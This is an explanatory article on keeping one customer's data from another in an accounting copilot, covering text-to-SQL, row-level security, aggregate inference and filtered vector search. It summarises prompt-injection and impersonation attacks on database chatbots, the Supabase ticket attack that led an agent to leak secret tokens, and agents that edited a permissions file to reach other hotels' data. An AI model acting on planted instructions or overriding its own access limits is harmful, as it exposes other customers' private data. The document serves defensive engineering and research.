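So far, the accounting company's invoice service has run queries that its engineers wrote in advance. But customers also ask questions that no engineer planned for, such as which suppliers have raised their prices since March. Many copilots therefore let the model write the database query, a technique called text-to-SQL. The engineers' code used to include the tenant condition, but with text-to-SQL the developer has to decide where to put it.

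### From a question to a query

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) describes how Langchain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software, queries a database. The process is much like an ordinary tool call, except that the prompt includes a description of the tables and the model writes the query itself. Langchain stops the model at the end of the query and then runs the query, because otherwise the model would go on to generate made-up results.

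If the bookkeeper asks which invoices are overdue, the model might write:

```sql
SELECT invoice_id, supplier, amount
FROM invoices
WHERE status = 'overdue';
```

This is a fair translation of the question, but it returns invoices 1042, 1043 and 1044, two of which are Birch's. This happened without an attack. The bookkeeper didn't mention Alder because people rarely name their own employer when they ask about its bills.

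### Four places for the tenant restriction

The easiest place to restrict queries to one customer is the model's instructions. The company tells the model to limit every query to Alder, and the model usually adds `AND tenant_id = 'alder'`, which reduces the result to invoice 1043. If the model omits that condition, the database returns every row that matches the rest of the query, which could be all four.

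The company can instead check the query after the model has written it. Searching the text for the right condition isn't enough. A query for rows that belong to Alder *or* are overdue contains the condition and still returns all four. It is safer to have ordinary code rewrite the query, as Pedro and colleagues did, by replacing the table with a version that holds only the permitted rows:

```sql
SELECT invoice_id, supplier, amount
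FROM (SELECT * FROM invoices
      WHERE tenant_id = 'alder') AS own_invoices
WHERE status = 'overdue';
```

The outer query can now return only invoices 1041 and 1043, however it is written. This works as long as the code finds every place where a query reads the table, including indirect reads.

With a fixed function, the model doesn't write SQL at all. It chooses a function that lists invoices and supplies a status, and the server takes the tenant from the sign-in token:

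```sql
SELECT invoice_id, supplier, amount
FROM invoices
WHERE tenant_id = :tenant_from_token
  AND status = :status_from_model;
```

The model can't request Birch's rows because the function has no parameter that accepts "birch". However, the copilot can answer only the questions that its functions cover.

The last place is the database itself. Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide for each row whether the current user may read it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the rule could be:

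```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_rows ON invoices
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

The server sets `app.tenant` to "alder" before it runs the model's query, so even a request for the whole table returns only invoices 1041 and 1043. But if the model can write any query, it can write one that changes the setting, because PostgreSQL lets an ordinary role change custom settings like this one. The company can prevent this by giving each tenant its own database role and having the policy compare `tenant_id` with the role's name, though a company with 5,000 customers would then have 5,000 roles to manage.

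| Place | Rows the model can get if it writes any query it likes | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | All four | The model following them |
| Check on the query | Alder's two, if the check covers every route to the table | The checking code being complete |
| Fixed function | The model writes no query | Every function taking the tenant from the token |
| Row-level security | Alder's two, if the query can't change the tenant value | The database role and the setting |

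### How well do instructions hold?

Pedro and colleagues tested a chatbot on a small job-advertising site with a PostgreSQL database. The chatbot's database connection could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard. The researchers chose seven attacks and ran each 30 times against GPT-3.5. They tried most of them on both a chatbot limited to one query per question and one that could run several. Every attack succeeded in every run, except that an attempt to falsify the chatbot's answers worked in only 60% of runs on the multi-query chatbot.

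In one test, the prompt named the user who was asking and told the model never to return anyone else's data. This stopped a direct request for another user's email address, because the model wrote a query that required the row to belong to both users, which no row could. But a user who claimed to be the other person got the address in all 30 runs. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need to know SQL when the chatbot's database account can read every table, because the model translates plain-language requests into SQL.

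Those success rates are out of date. GPT-4 was already harder to fool in the same study, and models have improved a lot since. More recent work measures how often a model writes a forbidden query when nobody is trying to trick it, which is closer to everyday use.

Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, added job roles and permissions to three existing collections of database questions. The resulting test has 53 databases and 21,502 combinations of a question and a role. Each model received the role's permissions in its prompt and had to write a permitted query or refuse. These are the percentages of requests on which four of the 13 models broke the rules:

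| Model | Spider (simplest) | BIRD | LiveSQLBench (hardest) | Small test of row rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.61 | 10.49 | 17.84 | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.89 | 7.70 | 13.28 | 2.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.00 | 29.66 | 25.37 | 25.97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.60 | 49.90 | 45.17 | 50.34 |

The first three columns concern permissions on tables and columns. The last is the closest to the accounting company's problem, because it limits roles to certain rows, such as one region's. That test is small, with 298 combinations from five Spider databases. At GPT-5's rate, a copilot that handled 10,000 such requests a day would write about 215 queries that broke the rules. GPT-5 also refused about 9% of requests in that test although they were permitted.

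This benchmark's count of violations includes cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns, so not every violation is a leak. For GPT-5-mini on BIRD, only about a third of the violations referred to a real column that the role couldn't read. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested and would probably do better. Still, violation rates rise with the difficulty of the question, especially with the number of tables it combines. Business databases tend to look more like LiveSQLBench than Spider.

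Fei and colleagues also tried removing forbidden columns from the database description given to the model. DeepSeek's violation rate fell from about 50% to 40%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 12.68% to 26.77% because it used the columns it could see or guessed at others when it should have refused. They also trained a small model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests, which cut its violation rate on Spider from about 50% to 6%. However, the trained model refused so much more often that its share of correct answers to permitted questions fell from about 61% to 45%.

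### Checking the query

A developer who doesn't trust the model that writes the query could have a second model check it. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared this arrangement with a single model that both decided whether to allow a request and wrote the query. With GPT-4o-mini, adding the checker cut the share of forbidden requests that got through from 29% to 14% on their version of the Spider benchmark, and from 24% to 5% on their version of BIRD. But more than a fifth of the requests it refused on BIRD should have been allowed.

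To score the models, both research teams used ordinary code to work out which queries were permitted. Fei and colleagues' code broke each reference query into its parts and compared the tables and columns with the role's permissions. A provider can do the same to the model's query before running it. Such code is also fast. Pedro and colleagues' rewriting program took 1.87 milliseconds on average and stopped the attack in which a user claimed to be someone else. Giving the chatbot's connection read-only access stopped attacks that changed data, but not those that read other people's data. Pedro and colleagues' defences don't include row-level security, although PostgreSQL offers it.

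Code can also be incomplete, most often in joins. A join combines rows from two tables, such as an invoice and the record of its supplier. Suppose the accounting company keeps one shared record for Norwell Packaging, which supplies both Alder and Birch. Birch created the record, and Birch's manager noted a negotiated discount in it. A query that joins Alder's invoices to the suppliers table can pass a check on `invoices.tenant_id` and still return Birch's note.

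In at least one live system, links between database tables can lead from one customer's data to another's. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) examined the database of a hotel management service in which many hotels share tables. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one hotel to another at least once. In the worst-affected link, 15.72% of rows did, because a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a record that a different hotel had created. Every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. An early version of their software logged only the main table of each query, so the log would not have shown that a query had read the guest records. The current version adds the tenant condition to every joined table and logs all the joined tables.

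### Fixed functions that aren't fixed enough

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows how a fixed function can fail. The researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, filled a file with invented customers and card details, and gave the agent restrictive instructions. They chose an action that fetches one reservation by its number, so that users would see only one booking at a time. But when they asked about several reservation numbers in one message, the agent ran the action once for each and returned other customers' card details. They also changed the price of a trip to $0, because the permission to edit a booking covered the price field.

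The action's narrow name was misleading, because the action limited how many records one call returned but not whose records they were. Like Dify, it lacked an ownership check, but here the user only had to ask. If the action had taken the customer's identity from the sign-in and compared it with the booking, the agent would have returned only that customer's trips, however many times it ran the action. The test used fake data and an agent that Tenable had configured itself, so it isn't evidence that any real business made this mistake. But it shows that an employee without security training could easily make it, and Copilot Studio is designed for such employees.

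A developer might also let the model name the tenant and have the server check that the user has access to it. This works for Alder's bookkeeper, who belongs to one tenant, but less well for an outside accountant who keeps the books of both Alder and Birch. If the accountant is preparing a report for Alder and a planted instruction makes the copilot request Birch's invoices, the server will approve the request because the accountant is allowed to see both. Birch's figures could then end up in Alder's report.

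Baig and colleagues tested this with hotel data. The user had access to three hotels but was working on one, and the researchers counted any data from the other two as a leak, though the user could have opened it directly. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations and compared three designs. Some of the trials used a hidden or blatant attack, and others a believable business reason for including another hotel. The results for the believable reason were:

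| Design | Trials | Trials that returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| The model names the hotel, and the server checks the user's access | 41 | 26 |
| The same, with an instruction never to fetch another hotel's data | 33 | 0 |
| The function has no hotel parameter | 56 | 12 |

In the first design, the agent requested another hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time. Claude Opus 5 requested it in all 18 of its trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 never did in 15 trials.

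The agents caused the 12 leaks in the last row by using the command line, not the function, to change the file where the test system kept the user's list of permitted hotels. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this 11 times and GPT-5.4-mini once. A value stored in a file the agent can edit is no safer than one the agent supplies, so the server has to read the tenant's identity from a signed token.

On these counts, the plain instruction did best. However, the researchers tested it only with Claude and GPT-5.6, neither of which leaked anything in the design without a hotel parameter. They didn't test it with the two models that produced all 12 leaks. The tests of blatant attacks have a similar gap. Baig and colleagues report no leaks in 108 such trials of the two safer designs, but they ran those trials only with models that had also resisted the same attacks in the weakest design. The experiment is good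 evidence that checking the user's access isn't enough when the user can access several tenants, but it doesn't establish that removing the hotel parameter works better than an instruction. The argument for removing it is logical rather than experimental, since a function can't pass on a choice it can't receive.

### When row-level security doesn't apply

Row-level security doesn't depend on which program sends the query, so it looks like the strongest of the four, but databases exempt some roles from it. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always skip the row rules. A table's owner normally skips them too, unless the owner turns on an option that applies the rules to owners. If a developer creates the invoices table and connects the copilot under the same account without turning on that option, the policy above won't protect the data,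 and the database won't show an error.

The best-known example, from 2025, involves Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers. The AI security company General Analysis imagined a developer who uses Cursor, an AI coding tool, to read support tickets from a Supabase database through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that the connection used the `service_role` role, which bypasses row-level security. An attacker who could only file a ticket put instructions for the agent in it. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the agent in the demonstration read a table of secret access tokens and wrote them into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

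Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer has reported a leak of this kind and that its row rules "remain fully enforced". It acknowledges that the MCP server was running with higher privileges in this case. The database did enforce its rules, but the word "enforced" could mislead customers because those rules exempt the role the agent was using. The agent was a developer's tool rather than a customer's copilot, but the accounting company would make the same mistake if it connected its copilot through an administrator's role.

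Supabase tried warning the model, within query results, not to follow instructions they contained, and tried using models to detect dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect an agent to live customer data. That is sensible for a coding tool, which can use test data, but a copilot that answers questions about unpaid bills has to read the real ones. Its developer therefore needs to connect it to the database through a role that the row rules cover.

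Reused connections are a less visible problem. Opening a database connection takes time, so most applications keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. Suppose the server sets a connection's tenant to "alder", answers the bookkeeper and returns the connection to the pool. The next request to use it comes from Birch. If a bug causes the server to skip setting the tenant, the database will apply Alder's setting and return Alder's invoices to Birch. This can happen even though the query is correct and the policy works, and there may be nothing unusual in the logs.

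Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for each request. They first described the added time as negligible, then measured it at 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. A server next to its database would connect faster, but the hotel service isn't set up that way, and the researchers now think they should reconsider the decision. A faster remedy in PostgreSQL is to make the setting expire at the end of each transaction (a group of database operations that succeed or fail together). If the next request then fails to set a tenant, the policy has no valid value to match and the query returns nothing, so the user may complain about missing data but doesn't see another customer's.

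Users can also get around the policy through views and functions. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. In PostgreSQL, a view normally reads its tables with the permissions of the view's owner, not those of the person using it. Suppose the accounting company's finance team used the account that owns the table to create a view of all overdue invoices for its monthly report. If the copilot's role can read that view, a query on it returns invoices 1042, 1043 and 1044, regardless of which tenant is set. Some functions also run with their owner's permissions.

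A developer can also use the same feature to strengthen isolation. In one of Baig and colleagues' designs, the application's account has no access to the tables and can read only views that include the tenant condition, so a query that names a table directly gets an error. The hotel service runs a weaker version, in which a module in the application adds the condition and the account can read everything. Code that bypasses the module would therefore get every hotel's data. The service uses this version because changing the live database requires formal approval.

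Developers may also be tempted to remove a restriction because it slows queries. For a user with access to several tenants, the obvious ways of writing the condition stopped the hotel database from using its index efficiently. One took 5.8 seconds on a large table, while a rewritten version with the same result took 0.1 seconds. The restriction can also make answers incomplete. In one large hotel table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. This is safe, but a copilot that adds up the visible rows will report the wrong total without any sign that rows are missing.

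### Views built for generated queries

Some database companies now offer features meant for queries that a model has written. Google's AlloyDB, a database compatible with PostgreSQL, has parameterized secure views. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* presents them as a way to run untrusted queries, "such as those translated from natural language". For the accounting company, such a view would be:

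```sql
CREATE VIEW my_invoices WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT invoice_id, supplier, amount, status
FROM invoices
WHERE tenant_id = $@tenant;
```

The orchestrator sends the database the model's query and, separately, the value of `tenant`, which it takes from the bookkeeper's token. The model can write any query on `my_invoices`, but the query can't change the tenant value because that value isn't part of it. One database role can serve all customers, so the 5,000 roles aren't needed. That role can read the view but not the table. In Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views*, an attempt to read the table directly returns a "permission denied" error.

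The `security_barrier` option guards against a subtler leak. A database may reorder the parts of a query to run it faster. If the model's query includes a function that reveals its inputs, perhaps in an error message, the database might run that function on Birch's rows before the tenant condition removes them. With `security_barrier`, the database applies the tenant condition first.

Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views* lists further restrictions. Queries can't insert, update or delete rows, change settings, or call the same feature again with a different tenant value. By default, they also can't retrieve the database's plan for running a query, because the plan could reveal something about hidden rows. These restrictions address the weakness in the PostgreSQL policy above, where a query could change its own tenant.

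The developer can still undo the protection by letting the model supply the tenant value. Google's guide for its *alloydb-ai-nl* query tool strongly recommends taking the value from the user's sign-in or fixing it in advance, so that the model never sees it. Someone also has to write the correct condition in each view and deny the role access to everything else. Google's documentation explains the design but reports no attacks against it, so the case for it rests on how it works rather than on test results.

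Google Cloud has announced the same feature for two of its other databases, Cloud SQL and Spanner. Oracle has a comparable feature, Virtual Private Database, which sets rules for rows and columns on tables or views. Oracle recommends using it for queries that its Select AI feature generates.

### What an average can give away

These controls all decide which rows a query may read, but sometimes the provider wants to use every tenant's rows. For example, the accounting company might offer a benchmark that compares how long Alder's customers take to pay with how long other firms' customers take. With row-level security on, an average over the payments table gives Alder only its own figure, 40 days. The accounting company therefore writes a function that runs with the table owner's permissions, averages all tenants' figures and returns one number.

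If Alder and Birch are the only two tenants, and the function returns 50 days, Alder can work out Birch's figure:

2 × 50 − 40 = 60 days

Alder has learned that Birch waits 60 days to be paid, which a competitor or a lender might like to know. The function worked as designed, and the copilot received none of Birch's rows. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a proposal for making database assistants safer, lists this kind of deduction as "aggregation inference". Fei and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark. They describe a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked, and say that ordinary permission rules can't handle this kind of inference.

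The usual defence is a minimum group size. If the function returns results only for groups of at least five companies, and five companies including Alder average 50 days, Alder can calculate that the other four average 52.5 days but can't tell which of them is Birch.

But a user who can ask about more than one group can subtract one group's total from another's. Suppose ten companies in Birch's town wait an average of 51 days, and the nine that aren't cafés wait an average of 50. Both groups are well above the minimum size. The ten waits add up to 510 days and the nine to 450, so Birch, the only café, waits 60 days. A user can also subtract the total before Birch joins a group of nine from the total afterward, if the other nine companies' figures stay the same.

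An attacker can also fill a group with their own accounts. If the minimum group size is five, they could open four trial accounts as cafés in Birch's town and enter invoices that each took 40 days to be paid. If the five cafés' average is then 44, Birch's figure is 5 × 44 − 4 × 40, which is again 60. And if the benchmark is a total, one large company can make up nearly all of it, so anyone who sees the total can estimate roughly how large that company is.

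A copilot makes these subtractions easier. A benchmark page might offer three industries and two company sizes, and an engineer can check by hand that no two of those groups differ by only one company. If the copilot can average any group a user describes, there are too many pairs to check. The company running the copilot would do better to give it a fixed function that returns figures for a short list of groups, calculated once a month from customers who have been paying for some time. It should also apply the minimum group size to the difference between any two groups, as well as to each group.

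Rounding helps a little. If the company rounds averages to the nearest five days, an answer of "50" in the two-company case could mean anything from 47.5 to 52.5, so Alder learns only that Birch's figure is between about 55 and 65. Adding a random amount to each answer can hide more. In differential privacy, the formal version of this method, the company chooses how much randomness to add so that adding or removing any one company makes little difference to what an observer can conclude. Small groups need more randomness, which makes the benchmark less useful. The company also has to limit how many different answers it gives, because a user who collects enough of them can average out the randomness.

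## Why does shared document search return other customers' files, and does filtering stop it?

Document search returns the passages that best match a question, and there is always a best match, even if it belongs to another customer. For the bookkeeper's question about late fees, it could be a clause from one of Birch's contracts. A database query for overdue invoices, by contrast, returns only the rows that meet its conditions.

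### How similarity search ranks passages

The accounting company splits each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. A program called an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks about similar things get similar numbers even when their wording differs, so a search for "late fee" can find a clause about interest on overdue sums. The company stores the embeddings, also called vectors, in a vector database along with the text of the chunks.

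When a question arrives, the same model converts it into an embedding, and the database looks for the nearest chunks. *The Good and The Bad* (2024) defines the result as the k documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, where the developer chooses k. Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the bookkeeper's question becomes (8, 3):

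| Chunk | Owner | Embedding | Distance from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, Norwell Packaging contract | Birch | (8, 4) | 1.0 |
| Late payment, Dunmore Timber contract | Alder | (6, 3) | 2.0 |
| Delivery times for oak | Alder | (1, 9) | 9.2 |

If k is 2, the copilot's model receives both late-payment clauses and can leak Birch's to the bookkeeper. If k is 1, the model receives only Birch's clause, so it may also mislead the bookkeeper with a confident answer about a fee that Alder never agreed to.

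The distance depends only on the embeddings, which depend only on the text. Neither contains any information about who may read the chunk. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap, and point out that keyword search has it too. They write the condition for secure retrieval in terms of a query q, a user u and a document d. The search should return d only if

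relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the policy that determines which documents each user can access. Raising θ can't replace the policy, because another tenant's document may be the most relevant one in the index, as Birch's clause is here.

Some developers left out the access policy. ISC2's *Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026), by a security reviewer who works with public agencies, describes data owners asking what would happen if an assistant retrieved a passage that the user wasn't authorized to see. Early designs often had little in the retrieval path to prevent this, even where a security team had reviewed the guardrails. Vector databases were also first released without the access controls that relational databases had gained over forty years, and early releases of several had no authentication, according to *Data Governance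 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### An experiment with and without a filter

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, measured how much difference the policy makes. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and gave each 100 documents, with some overlap in topics. They sent 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents. Another 90 probes contained prompt injections, such as attempts to override the system's instructions or impersonate someone in a different role.

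Each probe ran in four configurations. In two of them, a gate applied attribute-based access control, which compares attributes of the user, such as team or project, with attributes attached to the document. A rule like "users may read their own team's files" covers new employees and new files without anyone updating a list of names. The gate denied access unless a rule permitted it. Before the search, it checked whether the user could use the document store, and afterward it checked whether the user could see each retrieved chunk.

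The configurations also differed in where the orchestrator ran. With client-side orchestration, software on the customer's side calls the search and passes the results to the model. With server-side orchestration, the client sends only the question, and the provider's server does both of these steps.

| Orchestration | Gate | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
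| Client-side | Off | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |
| Client-side | On | None | None |
| Server-side | Off | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) |
| Server-side | On | None | None |

Arceo and Narsing counted a leak whenever the search returned at least one unauthorized chunk, whether or not the model repeated it. That is a sensible definition of a cross-tenant leakage rate, because anything in the model's input may end up in the answer.

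The leak rates without the gate are unsurprising because the probes asked for another tenant's documents, the index held only 300 documents, and nothing filtered the results. An attacker could get the files with a normal search, without tricking the model. The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones, presumably because text about overriding instructions resembles the documents less than an ordinary question does.

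With the gate on, the injections failed because the policy check uses the user's identity and the document's attributes, not the wording of the question. If both are correct and the check always runs, injections can't get past it, so the lack of leaks in 300 trials is mainly evidence that the code worked. It doesn't rule out a low failure rate.

### Why the same score can mean less protection

Client-side gating also scored zero, but only because the test client always called the gated search. A customer who tampers with the client could call an ungated search instead, which would bring back the leaks. The probes didn't test this. With server-side orchestration, the customer can't control how the search runs, so altering the client doesn't remove the check.

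This argument holds only if the client can call an ungated search. If the accounting company put the gate inside every search function its server offers, an altered client would get nothing extra from the index. But Arceo and Narsing have other reasons for moving orchestration to the server. A client that runs tools itself can misuse them, and one that manages the conversation can carry text from one context into another.

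The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search: about 14 for the authentication server, about 5 to find the tenant's document store, and less than 1 to evaluate the policy. Users wouldn't notice this, because the model took three to seven seconds to reply. Server-side orchestration added much more, about three seconds per question. With 25 requests running at once, the gated system handled 2.6 queries a second instead of 4.2. Arceo and Narsing attribute the delay to an extra round trip for tool calls, and expect users to see the first words sooner if the server sends the answer as the model writes it.

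They also conclude that gating doesn't reduce throughput, but their figures are too uneven to show that the gate has no effect. At 25 simultaneous requests, the client-side rate fell from 5.4 queries a second to 4.2 with the gate on, while the server-side rate rose from 2.2 to 2.6. Noise may explain both changes.

The experiment leaves out much of what goes wrong in real systems. A mock service matched tokens to tenants, so an error like the one in Entra ID couldn't occur. The documents were synthetic, and Arceo and Narsing assumed that each had the correct owner's label. They excluded insider attacks, a compromised server, and side channels such as cache timing. Each test user belonged to only one tenant, unlike the outside accountant who works for both Alder and Birch. Arceo and Narsing help build OGX, the open-source software they tested. They say companies in telecommunications, finance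 and other industries use it, but they report no measurements from those companies.

### Filtering before or after the search

The database can apply the policy before or after the search. If it filters first, it finds the nearest five chunks among Alder's only. If it filters afterwards, it finds the nearest chunks in the whole index and discards those that aren't Alder's. Either way, Birch's clause stays out of the model's input, but filtering afterwards may leave few results or none.

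Developers who filter afterwards usually fetch extra results to allow for this. Suppose the company fetches 25 chunks to fill five places, and Alder owns 1% of the index. If the results mirror the index, the expected number of Alder's chunks among them is

25 × 0.01 = 0.25

The chance that none of the 25 chunks are Alder's is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. The company would have to fetch 500 chunks to expect five of Alder's. If it had 5,000 customers of equal size, it would have to fetch 25,000.

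Real results don't match the index exactly. If the bookkeeper names Dunmore Timber, Alder's contract should rank near the top. But a general question about late fees matches a clause in nearly every customer's contracts, and Alder's may be far down the list.

Arceo and Narsing tested this with a database that can filter only after the search, again fetching five times as many chunks as they needed. They measured recall, the share of the relevant chunks that the search found. The last column below shows the chance that any particular chunk would be among the 25 fetched if the search picked chunks at random:

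| Chunks in the index | Measured recall | 25 divided by the number of chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

The search did four times as well as chance at every index size, but its recall fell at the same rate as chance as the index grew. At 50,000 chunks, it found about one in 500 of the chunks it should have found. No unauthorized chunk got through, so the system was safe, but it was almost useless. The accounting company's copilot might tell the bookkeeper that no contract mentions a late fee, even if one does. Enough complaints about such answers might tempt a developer to loosen the filter.

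The measured figures all equal 100 divided by the number of chunks. Real documents are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so it probably comes from the artificial data. The test shows that recall can fall sharply, but it doesn't predict the recall of any particular product.

### Does filtering inside the database solve it?

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the tenant filter during the search, and say that recall then stays perfect at any size. They list pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, as one such database. However, *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) says pgvector searches its index first and then discards the chunks that don't match the filter. The paper predicts poor recall when few chunks match. Unauthorized chunks never leave the database, so the security is the same, but Alder's bookkeeper could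 still get an empty result.

The difficulty comes from the shortcuts that make vector search fast. Comparing a question with every vector in a large index is slow, so databases use indexes that usually find the nearest vectors without checking them all. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to others near it, and the search follows these links towards the question. If only 1% of the chunks belong to Alder, most of the chunks the search reaches belong to other customers, and it may stop before finding enough of Alder's. In tests with narrow filters on ranges of values, *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) found that HNSW often failed when the filter was applied after the search, while indexes that divide vectors into clusters had reliable recall.

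*RACORN* (2026) tested filters that let through between 3% and 0.1% of an index. Two search methods designed for filtered queries never reached a recall of 0.9 when 1% or less of the index passed the filter, and their recall stayed below 0.03 at 0.1%. Ordinary HNSW kept its recall, but searches took roughly ten times as long when a tenth as many entries passed the filter.

At 0.1%, the fastest method was also the simplest, which was to compare the question with each vector in a ready-made list of permitted ones. It was 6 to 238 times as fast as the new method that *RACORN* proposes. The result is more believable because it is unfavorable to the paper's own method.

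A multi-tenant copilot can have such a list ready, because it has a record of which chunks belong to Alder before anyone asks a question. If Alder has 500 chunks, the database makes 500 comparisons, which takes very little time, and finds the true nearest five. Milvus, another vector database, searches its vectors one by one when fewer than 3% match, according to *EMA* (2026). For a customer that owns most of an index, filtering afterwards may be faster, because the search discards little. The developer can therefore mostly avoid the trade-off between safety and recall, provided they test the search with a small tenant in a full index, since a demonstration with three customers and 300 documents wouldn't reveal the problem.

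The company could also give each tenant its own index or its own partition of a shared one. Gaire and colleagues cite Amazon's guidance, which recommends separate indexes or filters by namespace (a labelled section of an index). They add that without such measures, a customer could write queries designed to match another tenant's data, although the results above suggest that ordinary questions are enough to retrieve it.

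### Labels that are out of date or wrong

Every filter relies on a label that a person or program attached to the chunk when it entered the index. Arceo and Narsing assume that these labels are correct and never change. That is reasonable for tenant labels, since contracts rarely pass from one customer to another, but it doesn't hold for permissions within a tenant, because people change jobs and directors restrict access to folders.

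Suppose a director at Alder removes the warehouse clerk's access to a payroll letter at noon, but the index copies permissions from the document store only at midnight. For twelve hours, the clerk can't open the letter but can still ask the copilot about its contents. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) trace both out-of-date data and leaks between tenants to keeping vectors in one system and their metadata in another. They put both in a single PostgreSQL database and tested it with 50,000 documents. They report that this removed the update delay and the leaks, and cut the time for single-tenant queries by 74%. Using one database also lets row-level security cover chunks as well as invoices.

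A single database doesn't help when the original file is in another company's service, because the index still holds a copy. The orchestrator can instead check the user's access to each chunk with the original service just before sending it to the model. With five chunks per question, this takes at most five checks. It catches access withdrawn since the last update, but not access granted since then, because the filter has already discarded those chunks. Users will sometimes miss a file they could open, which is better than seeing one they shouldn't.

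Wrong labels are worse because they can expose one tenant's files to another. Suppose the outside accountant uploads Birch's lease while signed in to Alder's account. The system labels the lease "alder", and a correctly working filter then shows it to Alder's staff. A test that compares labels would count this as an authorized result, so the measured cross-tenant leakage rate can be zero however many files are mislabelled. The company could hold uploads that name another customer until someone checks them, which would catch some mistakes but also delay many legitimate letters.

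Links between documents cause a similar problem. Some systems store facts from many documents as a graph, and a search can start from a file the user is allowed to read and follow a link to one they aren't. This resembles the joins that led from one hotel's bookings to another's guest records. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a defence that checks authorization at every step through the graph. According to the survey, access and privacy controls commonly involve some loss of speed, usefulness or search quality.

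OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, covers shared vector stores in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. One of its scenarios is the leak described here, in which a search for one group returns another group's embeddings. It recommends strict partitions between groups, vector stores that enforce permissions, data classification, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. This is sound advice about the filter, but it doesn't explain how to keep permissions current after indexing, which may be the harder job.

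Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth in OWASP's 2026 top ten, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*. They ranked eighth before, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the scope of the entry hasn't changed. A vote among practitioners accounts for three quarters of the ranking and data on past incidents for one quarter, so a drop of one place is weak evidence that providers have fixed anything.

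### Embeddings can reveal the text

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can read the documents. It cites research from 2023 in which Morris and colleagues recovered most of a text from its vector. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, part of a risk framework for the financial industry, gives a similar warning. A developer might still protect the embeddings less carefully than the contracts, because a list of a thousand numbers looks as unreadable as encrypted data.

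The company therefore has to protect embeddings, including those in backups, as strictly as the contracts. When Alder deletes a contract, the company has to delete that contract's embeddings too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also argues that embeddings of personal data don't count as pseudonymised under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A filter inside the copilot doesn't stop an outsider who can connect to the vector database directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG, calls such misconfigured access an overlooked risk.

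### Answers that more than one person will see

The condition P(u, d) covers only the user who asks. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this isn't enough when other people will see the answer. Suppose Dunmore Timber's sales manager emails Alder about a late payment, and Alder's bookkeeper asks the copilot to draft a reply. The search may use Alder's cash forecast, because the bookkeeper is allowed to read it. But the reply goes to Dunmore's sales manager, who isn't allowed to read the forecast.

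Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose that the system check every participant before any content reaches the model:

P(u, d) = permit for every person u who will see the result

If one participant lacks permission to read a document, a copilot that only drafts messages must ask the user for consent before including it, and one that sends messages by itself must leave it out. The same rule applies to co-authors of a shared document, and it would have limited what colleagues can read in Security Copilot's shared sessions.

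The proposal protects the forecast even if hidden text in the supplier's email completely fools the model, because the forecast is never in the input. Bhatt and colleagues contrast this with filters for suspicious instructions or sensitive output, which catch an attack only some of the time. They describe a reply that hides a revenue figure in a meeting date, which an output filter would have trouble recognising.

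The rule may block too much. Dunmore Timber has no access to any of Alder's files, so the copilot would need consent to use almost anything from them in a reply to Dunmore, even the date Alder plans to pay. If the copilot asks for consent twenty times a day, people will approve without reading. In Bhatt and colleagues' own example, the user reviews the draft and sends it without noticing the hidden figure.

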